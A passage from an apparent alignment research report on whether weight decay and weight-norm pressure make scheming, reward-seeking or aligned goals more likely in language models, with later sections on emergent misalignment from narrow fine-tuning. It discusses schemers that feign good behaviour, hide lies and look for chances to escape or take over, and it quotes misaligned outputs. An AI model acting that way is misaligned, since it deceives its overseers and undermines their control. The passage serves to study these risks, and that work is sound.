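| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 0.0004 | 7.1 trillion | 423,000 | at most 17 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 0.00026 | 45 trillion | 447,000 | 9 |

Apte also lists GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three large open models trained with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and peak learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.00025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these settings for their leading models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for those models.

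Nanda and colleagues' grokking runs lasted 40 timescales, and their networks generalized after about ten. So the large pretraining runs are long enough for an unused circuit to disappear, and the longest is about as long as a complete grokking experiment, measured in timescales. But a long run does not guarantee that one useful circuit will replace another. One network in Varma and colleagues' experiments still relied partly on memorization after 10,000 timescales.

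Weight decay also shrinks a circuit less if the circuit falls out of use late in training, because the learning rate drops toward the end and weight decay weakens with it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained at its peak learning rate until 28 trillion tokens. The rate then fell to a tenth of the peak by 40 trillion and stayed there until 45 trillion. A weight that became idle at 28 trillion tokens would keep 16% of its size at the end, and one that became idle at 40 trillion would keep 88%.

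Some developers now weaken late decay further. Apte notes that Thinking Machines Lab trained its large Inkling model with a decay step proportional to the square of the learning rate, which kept the overall size of the weights stable. Under Apte's version of this rule, the weight that became idle at 28 trillion tokens would keep 28% of its size, and the one that became idle at 40 trillion would keep almost 99%.

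### How the best coefficient changes with the length of training

The best decay coefficient for a language model depends on how many steps the run has. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models and measured the decay timescale as a fraction of the run:

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $D$ is the total amount of training data, and $\eta$ is the peak learning rate. The best value of $\tau$ fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tokens per weight, from around 1 at one token per weight to around 0.01 at 1,000. The law implies about five timescales per run at 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that usually gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, and about 100 at 1,000 tokens per weight.

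Wang and Aitchison had found a simpler rule for training that repeats its data. They trained a 124-million-weight language model for about four passes over a quarter, half and all of a text collection. The best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same, so the best weight decay coefficient fell as the dataset grew.

The Bayesian formula $\lambda = 1/(N\sigma^2)$ also predicts a smaller coefficient for a larger dataset, so that result cannot show whether weight decay works as a prior or as a control on how long updates last. Batch size gives a better test, because a prior over weights should not depend on how many examples go into each step. If weight decay instead controls a moving average of updates, the best coefficient should rise with batch size, because larger batches cover the same data in fewer steps and each step must then discard more of the earlier updates.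 When Bergsma and colleagues doubled the batch size and kept the amount of data fixed, the best coefficient also doubled, up to quite large batches.

Tuning the weight decay coefficient changed the loss only slightly. For a model with 610 million weights trained at the best batch size, the usual value of 0.1 was as good as a tuned one. At a batch size 32 times as large, tuning lowered the loss from 2.923 to 2.891. For a smaller model trained on 200 tokens per weight, it lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. These losses are averages, so the effect on rare inputs could still be larger.

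### Strong decay when data repeats

Weight decay makes a much larger difference when a model sees the same text many times and could memorize it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on repeated passes through only 200 million tokens of web text. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, too many passes made the loss on unseen text rise while the training loss kept falling. A model with 1.4 billion weights also did worse than one with 600 million, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each.

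They then tuned the decay coefficient as well. The loss now fell steadily as the models grew, and the best coefficient for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value.

| Weights in the model | Passes through the data | Peak learning rate | Best decay coefficient | Decay timescales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 10 |
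| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 10 |

The last column follows from their batches of 64 sequences and a learning rate that falls to zero. Their runs last about as many timescales as the large pretraining runs, despite using much larger coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.1, the largest model's run would have lasted only about 0.3 timescales, so much of the increase in the coefficient makes up for the short run.

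Later studies of repeated data fit this explanation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives a coefficient of only 0.3 for a model with 1.5 billion weights that made 20 passes through a billion tokens. But that run took about 76,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.001, so it lasted at most 23 timescales. The best coefficient also depends on how easily the model can overfit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that more repetition requires stronger decay, with coefficients as high as 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the best value rose from 0.1 to 1.0 as the computing budget grew. That rise took more than ten times as much computation with 400 million unique tokens as with 100 million.

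In this setting, weight decay clearly affects which function a model learns, because it determines how much the model overfits. The setting is the closest language model counterpart to the grokking experiments, where networks also see the same examples repeatedly. But Kim and colleagues compared losses and did not check whether one circuit replaced another inside the models.

Their results also don't show whether small weights caused the improvement. Tuning the peak learning rate did not prevent overfitting at a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, but the search allowed no rate above 0.003, and matching the effective learning rate of a run with strong decay would require a learning rate that keeps rising. Answering the question would require repeating the matched-rate experiments on data that a model can memorize.

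Most large models have had enough text to avoid heavy repetition. That may change, since Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining computation grows fourfold.

### Forgetting benchmark questions

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how long a memory lasts by mixing test questions into the training data. When questions were repeated 144 times throughout a short run, a model with 124 million weights answered 96% of them correctly, compared with 42% of similar questions it had not seen.

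A longer run included the repeated questions only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After another 12.5 billion tokens, the model did no better on them than on new questions. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it kept part of its advantage on the repeated questions, so forgetting them completely required fresh data.

They then restarted training from the point just after the insertion, using four decay coefficients. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. Forgetting took tens of thousands of steps at a coefficient of 0.1, but only about a hundred at the strongest setting. In every case the model forgot faster than decay alone would shrink an old update. It also forgot without any weight decay, so new updates must have overwritten some of what it had memorized.

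The effect also appears in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps, which made up 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. They estimate from the decay settings that OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its original training run by the end of that run. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate that the model had forgotten the data from the first 10%, assuming a decay coefficient of 0.1.

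An early example can still matter after its update has faded, because it may have changed the course of later training. The estimates cover only how much of each update directly remains in the final weights.

The forgetting experiments resemble the cleanup phase of grokking, in which weight decay removes memorized answers, but they differ in two ways. A grokking network keeps training on the memorized examples, so it must still fit them by some other means. Bordt's models had moved on to other text, so keeping the answers no longer lowered their training loss. Also, in grokking a general rule replaces the memorized answers, while these models only returned to their ordinary accuracy.

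The experiments are therefore good evidence that pretraining erases what the data stops reinforcing, but they do not show that weight decay selects the circuit with the smaller norm when the data reinforces both. The models also retained questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly over training, which supports this reading.

### Similar loss, different models

Han and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss are not interchangeable, which suggests that weight decay does more than set the speed of learning. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights using different decay coefficients and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, reading comprehension and avoiding harmful answers.

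The weight decay coefficient that gave the best fine-tuned model was usually larger than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In a long training run of 140 tokens per weight, the pretraining loss was 2.609 at a coefficient of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the models pretrained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the model pretrained at the usual value of 0.1, and the 0.3 model did best.

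Strong decay also lowered the rank of some attention matrices, as an earlier section described. With strong decay, linear classifiers could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the models' activations across the layers. Strong decay also reduced overfitting, measured as the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new text.

Each of these changes could help a model adapt to new tasks, but Han and colleagues did not test which one did. Models with stronger decay also had a higher effective learning rate during pretraining, which may explain all of these changes. The experiments do establish that average loss does not capture some differences that matter later.

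### Training speed and slow erasure

The two main accounts of weight decay in language models are that it controls the speed of training and that it slowly erases whatever the data does not keep refreshing. They are easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose a layer has a norm of 1 and an idle part of size 0.5, and normalization makes the overall scale of the layer irrelevant. There are two ways to maintain the same effective learning rate for two decay timescales:

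1. With weight decay, new updates hold the layer's norm at 1 while the idle part shrinks to 0.07. It then makes up 7% of the norm.
2. Without weight decay, the learning rate rises and the norm grows to 7.4. The idle part stays at 0.5, but it again makes up 7% of the norm.

The layer computes the same function in both cases. Wang and Aitchison proved a more general version of this for AdamW in fully scale-invariant networks. For example, suppose one run uses a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, and a second uses a learning rate of 0.003, a decay coefficient of 0.01 and initial weights ten times as large. If the second run also rescales a small constant in the optimizer, the two networks give the same outputs throughout training, although the second network's weights are always ten times as large.

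Training can erase old circuits in such a network even without pressure toward small weights. The matched-rate experiments show that language models can reach the same loss without explicit weight decay, but not that models trained this way retain more of what they learned early.

Experiments with temporary weight decay support the view that training speed explains why weight decay improves loss. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied decay to a model with 1.4 billion weights for the first 44% of training and then switched it off. At that point, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay, and its weight norms were 12% to 16% as large. It overtook the other model after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower. Its weights were still smaller at the end, so each update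 had continued to change them by a larger proportion.

Arefin and colleagues tested whether small weights themselves caused the benefit of early decay by training smaller models with every weight norm fixed at its initial value. They copied only the relative size of each step, from one run with early decay and one without. Using the step sizes from the run with decay improved the final loss by 0.022 to 0.023, compared with a difference of 0.017 between the original runs. Since all the norms were fixed, a preference for small weights could not have produced this improvement.

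A short period of weight decay at the start of training improved the final loss, but a period of the same length and strength starting 60% of the way through training made it worse. If the benefit came from removing unneeded weights, late decay should have helped too, unless training ended before the model had recovered from it.

The evidence so far suggests that weight decay affects average loss in ordinary pretraining mostly through the effective learning rate. Weight decay also erases circuits, but only those that the training data no longer reinforces. A schemer's goal would not be one of these if it helped produce the model's good behavior, because the loss gradient would keep reinforcing it. Weight decay could then remove the goal only by favoring a more efficient circuit with the same outputs, as in Varma and colleagues' theory, and none of the language model experiments above demonstrates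 such a replacement.

### Post-training

A schemer's goal is usually expected to form in post-training, when reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. The learning rates are much lower at this stage. Take a rate of 0.000001, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 1,000 steps:

$$\lambda\sum_t \eta_t = 0.1 \times 0.000001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.0001$$

Weight decay would shrink an idle weight by 0.01% over the whole run. The decay timescale would be 10 million steps. Even the largest coefficient in Kim and colleagues' table, 3.2, would shrink it by only about 0.3%.

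| Phase | Learning rate | Steps | Shrinkage of an idle weight at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pretraining run | 0.00026 at its peak | 447,000 | 99.99% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 1% |

The first row uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's settings, and the others are illustrations. The leading companies may run reinforcement learning for longer or at higher learning rates, but to reach one timescale they would need a product of learning rate and steps 10,000 times the third row's.

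Updates from rewards can move the weights much further than decay can. Over 1,000 steps in the same direction, AdamW could move a weight by about 0.001, which is 2.6% of a weight of 0.039. Decay would move that weight by 0.000004, about 250 times less. Even if the steps pointed in random directions, they would move the weight by about 0.00003, which is still more than decay would. The updates could raise or lower the overall norm, depending on their direction, but by at most about 2.6% at these settings.

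Implicit norm pressure is also unlikely to fill the gap. Lyu and Li's theorems assume a fixed classification task in which the network already classifies every training example correctly, and the pressure they describe acts very slowly. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps generating new examples as the model's behavior changes, and the model often fails at them.

Weight decay in pretraining can still have an indirect effect, because it shapes the network that post-training starts from. Han and colleagues found that pretraining decay can change what a model learns later, although they used only supervised fine-tuning and did not study goals. If a circuit for pursuing some goal existed after pretraining, decay during a short reinforcement learning run would barely shrink its weights, even if the circuit were idle for the whole run.

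So weight decay in post-training is too weak to make a model replace an established goal with one that requires a smaller weight norm. Because post-training updates are so small, which goal a model acquires should depend more on how far the pretrained weights have to move than on the total norm of the finished network.

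## What a goal costs in weight norm when the model already has the concept

A language model learns many concepts during pretraining, probably including helpfulness, honesty and reward. To give the model a goal, post-training only has to connect one of these concepts to the model's choices. The complexity this connection adds can depend heavily on whether we measure it by weight norm or description length.

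### Goals as pointers

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes such a connection as a pointer. Early in training, a model's behavior depends on rough stand-ins for what the developers want, such as a detector for gold coins in a game about collecting them. As the model learns about the world, it forms a better account of what the developers want, and training can then replace the stand-ins with a pointer to that account. The pointer can be short even if the concept is complex, because the model's knowledge of the world already includes the details.

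Hubinger still expects an accurate pointer to be hard to learn, and compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That rule usually picks out the mother, but it fails if a human raises the duckling. Similarly, "whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" agree in most training situations, and a model that learns the wrong one loses some performance whenever they differ.

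According to Hubinger, a schemer avoids this problem. It can keep a crude goal, such as having gold coins in the long term, and work out what the developers want each time it acts. The result exists only in the model's activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. Scheming therefore takes extra computation, but the weights don't have to specify what the developers want.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says this argument requires a pointer to the true goal to take "many more bits" than a very simple long-term goal, where the bits are roughly the description length of each goal given a good world model. Predicting text probably doesn't meet this condition, because it is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. The argument therefore applies mainly to training with more complicated objectives.

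Robert Kirk, commenting on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, objected that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training objective, because it could not plan to do well on the objective without one. An aligned model could use that pointer as its goal. Its goal would then take about as many bits as the schemer's pointer to a different goal.

### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith estimated how many weights a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes about a million weights at most. A schemer whose goal took a single weight would save 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the model.

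But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate it, so only the pointers can differ. Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, or about $10^{15}$. That is very generous, at a thousand concepts per weight. A code can give each concept its own 50-bit string, so pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

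Fifty bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but how much the difference matters depends on how strongly training favors short descriptions. If every extra bit halved the probability of a goal, 50 extra bits would make it about $10^{15}$ times less likely. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming such a preference, but does not take it for granted. Hubinger considers the actual gap between schemers and aligned models unknown. A gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require fundamentally different training.

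Carlsmith also compares the savings from a simpler goal with the extra reasoning a schemer must do. If a model can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to behave well takes ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation. Even the million weights estimated for honesty are only 0.0001% of the model. Carlsmith therefore expects the extra reasoning to matter more than the simpler goal, but thinks noise in training could easily outweigh both. Simplicity thus contributes little to Carlsmith's overall estimate of a 25% or so chance that standard training of a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model would produce a schemer.

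### Doubts about goal slots and arbitrary goals

These estimates assume that a model has a "goal slot", a place where training can replace one goal with another without changing anything else. Carlsmith doubts that networks are so neatly organized. If strategic reasoning needs its own weights, a schemer differs from an aligned model in more than its goal.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that goal slots are inefficient, because the rest of the network would have to keep information that might be useful for any goal the slot could hold. A network trained for particular tasks can specialize. On this view, a model learns many context-dependent habits, and a "goal" is at most a convenient summary of them.

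A pointer to a complex concept may be no longer than a pointer to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more weights to represent, but once a model has both concepts, "pursue that" seems equally short for either. The lengths would differ if the model stored its concepts like numbered entries in a database, with simple ones first, but we have no particular reason to expect this.

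Carlsmith also doubts what the simplicity argument predicts. If training strongly favored the simplest long-term goal and the path of training made no difference, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximize hydrogen. Most accounts of scheming instead involve goals related to the training tasks. One could reply that relevance to training makes a goal simpler to adopt, and weight norm gives a reason why it would. But then the developers' goal and reward should also be simpler to adopt.

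### The same comparison in weight norm

The calculation below is an illustration with invented activations. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activations that stands for a concept. Suppose a feature has activation $a$ whenever the model makes a certain kind of choice, and a goal has to raise the score of one action by $b$. If $b = 1$, the action becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to each alternative. A new weight $w$ on the feature adds $wa$ to the score, so the goal needs

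$$w = \frac{b}{a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w^2 = \frac{b^2}{a^2}$$

With $b = 1$, a feature of activation 10 needs a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm. A feature of activation 2 needs a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.25. The weaker feature adds 25 times as much to the squared norm, although a pointer to either one may take 50 bits. Under the Gaussian code with a width of 0.1, the difference of 0.24 corresponds to 17 bits.

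A hydrogen feature that is never active during training has $a = 0$, so no weight on it can change the score. The model would also need weights that activate the feature whenever it makes a choice. A short pointer to hydrogen is therefore not enough to give the goal a low weight norm.

Copies of a feature reduce the squared norm needed, as they do in linear regression. With $k$ equally strong copies, it falls to $b^2/(ka^2)$. When $b = 1$, twenty-five copies with activation 2 need a squared norm of 0.01, the same as a single feature with activation 10.

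If two features fit the training data equally well, the solution with the smallest norm uses both, and each contributes in proportion to its squared activation. With activations of 10 and 2, the strong feature supplies 96% of the shift and the weak one 4%. This kind of norm pressure therefore produces a mixture of goals dominated by the strongest, whereas the shortest description would include only one.

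The calculation doesn't depend on weight decay, so it is also relevant to post-training, where weight decay has almost no effect. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to its starting point, so $b/a$ is also the distance the weights have to move. Adam at first moves all weights by similar amounts, so the largest single change matters more than the L2 norm. The 25 weak copies then need changes of only 0.02 each, compared with 0.1 for the single strong feature, which makes copies even more of an advantage.

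*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) provides some experimental support. In its experiments, networks trained on data in which a "core" feature predicted the label more reliably than a "shortcut" feature. When the shortcut's amplitude was high enough, networks could rely on it more than on the core feature. An image classifier likewise relied more on an object that covered more pixels, even though it was a less reliable predictor. However, these features were part of the input, while a goal would have to use features that the network had learned.

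### Why widely used features tend to be strong

Activations are themselves a product of training. Suppose the network makes a feature from an input of 1, using a weight of $s$, so that the feature's activation is $s$. If $m$ later computations each need to get a contribution of 1 from the feature, the total squared norm is

$$s^2 + \frac{m}{s^2}$$

This is smallest at $s = m^{1/4}$, so a feature with 16 uses should have an activation of 2, and one with 10,000 uses an activation of 10. Once the feature is strong, a new goal can use it without adding more weight norm to strengthen it.

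Pressure toward a low weight norm should therefore favor goals that use concepts the model already relies on in many places, even if their descriptions are long. Helpfulness could be one such goal, because an assistant needs the concept in almost every conversation. Reward could be another, if the model often predicts how its answers will score. Self-preservation could also be one, because people and characters in human writing often try to survive.

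Activation sizes are comparable only within one layer of one network. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function unchanged, but lowers the weight norm calculated for every goal.

### Goals that apply only in some contexts

Some goals should affect behavior only when a second feature is present, such as a sign that the model is writing code. A single weight per feature can't do this, because each feature would raise the score on its own. The network needs a gate, and one ReLU neuron is enough:

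1. Suppose both features have activation $a$ when present and 0 when absent. Give the neuron a weight of $w$ on each and a bias of $-wa$.
2. If only one feature is present, the neuron's input is $wa - wa = 0$, so it outputs nothing. If both are present, its output is $wa$.
3. An output weight $v$ must turn this into a shift of $b$, so $vw = b/a$.
4. Leaving out the bias, the squared norm is $v^2 + 2w^2$. By the balancing argument for ReLU neurons, its smallest value is $2\sqrt2\,b/a$.

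A neuron that responds to one feature needs only $2b/a$. For $b = 1$, the squared norms are:

| Connection | Activation 10 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, no neuron | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| One neuron, one feature | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| One neuron, two features | 0.28 | 1.41 |

The gate adds about 40% to the norm, much less than using a weak feature instead of a strong one. A goal built on strong features can therefore have a smaller norm than one built on a weak feature, even if only the first needs a gate.

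Description length increases faster than squared weight norm as the number of conditions grows. A neuron that detects $k$ features needs a squared norm of $2\sqrt k\,b/a$, while a code that names each feature takes about 50 bits per feature. Going from one condition to four doubles the squared norm but quadruples the description length.

The result depends heavily on how the network sets the neuron's threshold. If the norm includes the bias, the gated neuron at activation 10 needs 2.02, about ten times as much as the ungated one. In a layer without biases, a third feature that is always active at strength 10 could set the threshold, which would bring the total to 0.35. If the model already has a single feature for both conditions together, the goal needs no gate.

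### The intended goal

The best argument that norm pressure favors the developers' intended goal is that post-training constantly uses the relevant concepts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that written specifications of a model's behavior and the model's tendency to imitate humans could make the intended motivations especially salient. If salient concepts have strong features with many copies, connecting them to behavior takes little norm. A general goal such as "do what the user asks" would also need no gate.

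But the intended goal usually has exceptions. For example, an assistant should follow instructions unless they are harmful, and be honest without revealing confidential information. If ten exceptions each need a gated neuron with activation 10, together they add 2.8 to the squared norm, compared with 1.0 for one ungated neuron on a weak, unrelated feature. In that case the schemer's simpler goal would also have the smaller norm.

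A model doesn't have to store every exception separately, though. Kirk's objection applies here too. If a schemer can work out what the developers want, so can an aligned model whose goal is to do what they want. The aligned model would need one connection to a general concept and could derive the exceptions by the same reasoning as the schemer.

The intended goal also has a disadvantage unrelated to simplicity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that when the reward is flawed, a model that follows the developers' intentions can earn less reward than one that exploits the flaw. A slightly smaller weight norm is unlikely to make up for consistently lower reward.

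### Reward seeking

A reward seeker's goal is to score well in training, whatever the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could plausibly produce a reward seeker because this one goal applies in every context and leads directly to the rewarded behavior. The network therefore needs no weight norm for a gate that switches goals between contexts, or for a circuit that derives the rewarded behavior from some other aim.

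A model that cares about reward does need a strong feature for it. Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to literally care about the reward signal, because reward is hard to specify in terms of the things the model usually represents, such as people and tasks. But reinforcement learning on many kinds of task makes it repeatedly useful for a model to predict what a grader will accept, and by the calculation above, a feature with more uses should become stronger.

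Two recent results fit this expectation. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts out rare. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models that the grader and the developers or users wanted different things, and found that models from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with the grader. Neither result isolates the effect of weight norm, because reward seeking could spread simply by earning more reward.

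### Scheming

The argument that a schemer could have a low weight norm is that it reuses abilities the model already has. A model that can plan software projects already compares actions by their long-term results. If training connects a long-term goal to this planning ability, that ability can derive good behavior in training as a means to the goal. Hubinger therefore describes the change from a short-term to a long-term goal as short and simple.

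*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows that redirecting existing abilities can take very little information. Its reinforcement learning updates often fit in less than a kilobyte and came close to the performance of full fine-tuning. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, enough for 160 of Carlsmith's pointers. The method worked best with reinforcement learning on large models. But the experiments measured task performance and did not test whether the models acquired new goals. An update with few adjustable numbers can also have a large norm, since each number can be large or affect many weights.

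Schemers can also have many different goals, so training can select the one with the shortest pointer under description length, or the one with the strongest feature under weight norm. The goal with the strongest feature might be self-preservation. It might even be a form of helpfulness, if the model aims to help as many people as possible in the long run and concludes that it needs power to do so. The schemer's advantage is smaller in that case, because the intended goal would use much the same feature.

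Which goal has the smaller norm then depends on whether goals have a time limit by default. If a model represents outcomes without regard to time, a goal limited to the current task requires a gate, so the long-term goal has the smaller norm. Kirk suspects that extending a goal can be harder than limiting it, because a model may have learned behaviors tied to task length, such as starting to wrap up near the end.

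The main argument on the other side is that scheming needs additional circuits. Carlsmith says a schemer has to decide to behave well in training and keep checking whether it could escape or take over without getting caught. If it secretly undermines its developers in the meantime, it also has to keep its lies consistent. Any of this reasoning that ordinary planning can't handle would require more weights.

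Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some mechanism to stop seeking reward when this no longer serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises that mechanism, it might gradually disappear and leave an ordinary reward seeker. Weight decay is too weak in post-training to remove it, so other updates would have to overwrite it. The model may also have no separate circuit for this, since the same comparison of outcomes can lead it to behave well now and defect later.

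*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* raises the separate problem that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer, however, has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. If such a sign has an activation of only $a = 0.5$ and must shift a score by $b = 10$, one neuron needs a squared norm of $2b/a = 40$. A feature with an activation of 10 needs only 0.20 to shift a score by 1. But a capable model may have other reasons to recognize whether it is being tested, and earlier layers may already have turned the subtle signs into a strong feature.

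On balance, replacing description length with weight norm weakens the simplicity argument for scheming but doesn't reverse it. Arbitrary goals lose most of their advantage, because a pointer to a weak feature needs large weights even if its description is short. A schemer that combines a strong feature with existing planning circuits could still have a norm as small as an aligned model's.

### Quantities that nobody has measured

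The most basic unknown is how strong the competing features are when a model makes a choice. To measure this, researchers would need to compare features for helpfulness, reward and self-preservation in the same layers of the same model, on the inputs used in post-training. They would also need to count how many copies of each feature the model has. Nobody has done this for the features a schemer would use.

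The weight norm of a schemer's extra circuits is also unknown, and so is the weight norm needed to limit a goal to the current task. Both depend on how much of the model's existing planning circuitry a new goal can use. Looking at features alone can't settle this, because a strong feature for self-preservation may have no connection to the circuits that determine actions.

It is also unclear how large a difference in norm must be to affect training. A model with a trillion weights of typical size 0.039 has a squared norm of about 1.5 billion. The difference of 0.24 between the strong and weak features above is about one six-billionth of that, so Carlsmith's warning about noise applies to weight norm too. A real goal would affect many choices and need many connections, but nobody knows how many.

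A more direct approach is to train a model toward each of two goals that explain the same behavior, then compare the smallest weight changes that produce them. Researchers have made this kind of comparison in fine-tuning experiments on broad and narrow misalignment.

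## Evidence from narrow and general misalignment in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one field can make it misbehave in many others, which is called emergent misalignment. The training data fits both the rule "give harmful answers" and the rule "give harmful answers only in this field". Researchers have trained models to follow each rule and compared the weight changes.

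### How narrow training causes broad misbehavior

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

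Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the training answers matters more than their content.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced a clearer effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and the smallest had 500 million weights.

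### Forcing a narrow solution

Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* why training finds the general rule when the narrow one would have been enough. To compare the two rules, they first needed a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

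Adding good advice from other fields to the training data did not confine the misalignment to medicine. According to an earlier forum write-up of the experiments, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the share was much smaller, the model learned neither narrow nor broad misalignment well.

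They then added a penalty on changes in other fields. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance. Training minimized

$$E_{\text{medical}} + c\,D_{\text{other}}$$

where $E_{\text{medical}}$ is the loss on the bad medical answers, $D_{\text{other}}$ is the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the parallel examples, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

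| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 bad medical answers | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical answers diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical answers with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

Some models trained with a weak penalty seemed to have no general misalignment, but it appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight change, so training had only suppressed it. They used stronger penalties for the comparison, and scaling up the weight change in those models did not produce general misalignment.

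### Comparing the two solutions

Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of change, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two were adapters, which add the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. One adapter had rank 1 and the other rank 32. The researchers ran three tests:

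1. **Efficiency.** They rescaled each trained change to a range of norms and measured the loss on the bad medical answers at each. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss. Even then, its loss was higher than the general solution's.
2. **Stability.** They mixed noise into the trained numbers $x$ using $x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is perpendicular to $x$. If $y$ is as long as $x$, this turns $x$ without changing its length, by about 6 degrees for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three setups.
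3. **Reversion.** They removed the penalty from a narrow solution and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to general misalignment.

Soligo reports that adapters trained on all layers gave similar results. An adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 sometimes gave a narrow solution, but a weak one. This may be because the general solution depends on later layers that already respond to a broad concept of misbehavior, and few layers come after these three.

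### A small weight change with a large effect

The original weights stay frozen in these experiments, so the norm is the size of the change made by fine-tuning. By that measure, the general solution is simpler than the narrow one.

The general solution changes the model's outputs more than the narrow one does. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large, on both medical and general questions. The penalty explains this difference only on general questions. The forum write-up suggests that misalignment is a well-represented concept and that its direction has an unusually strong effect on later layers. The strong features discussed in the previous section would work in the same way.

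KL divergence can also be read as a code length, the number of extra bits needed to encode one model's answers with a code designed for the other's. By this measure, the general solution takes about twice as many extra bits as the narrow one, although its weight change is smaller.

The general rule is simpler under other codes as well as under the norm. "Give harmful answers" is shorter than "give harmful answers if the question is medical". A weight change that tolerates more noise relative to its size also takes fewer bits in Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code, provided that the code's width suits the size of the change. The experiment therefore can't show whether training favors small weight changes or short descriptions of them. A better test would use a narrow rule that needs a smaller weight change than the general rule but has a longer description.

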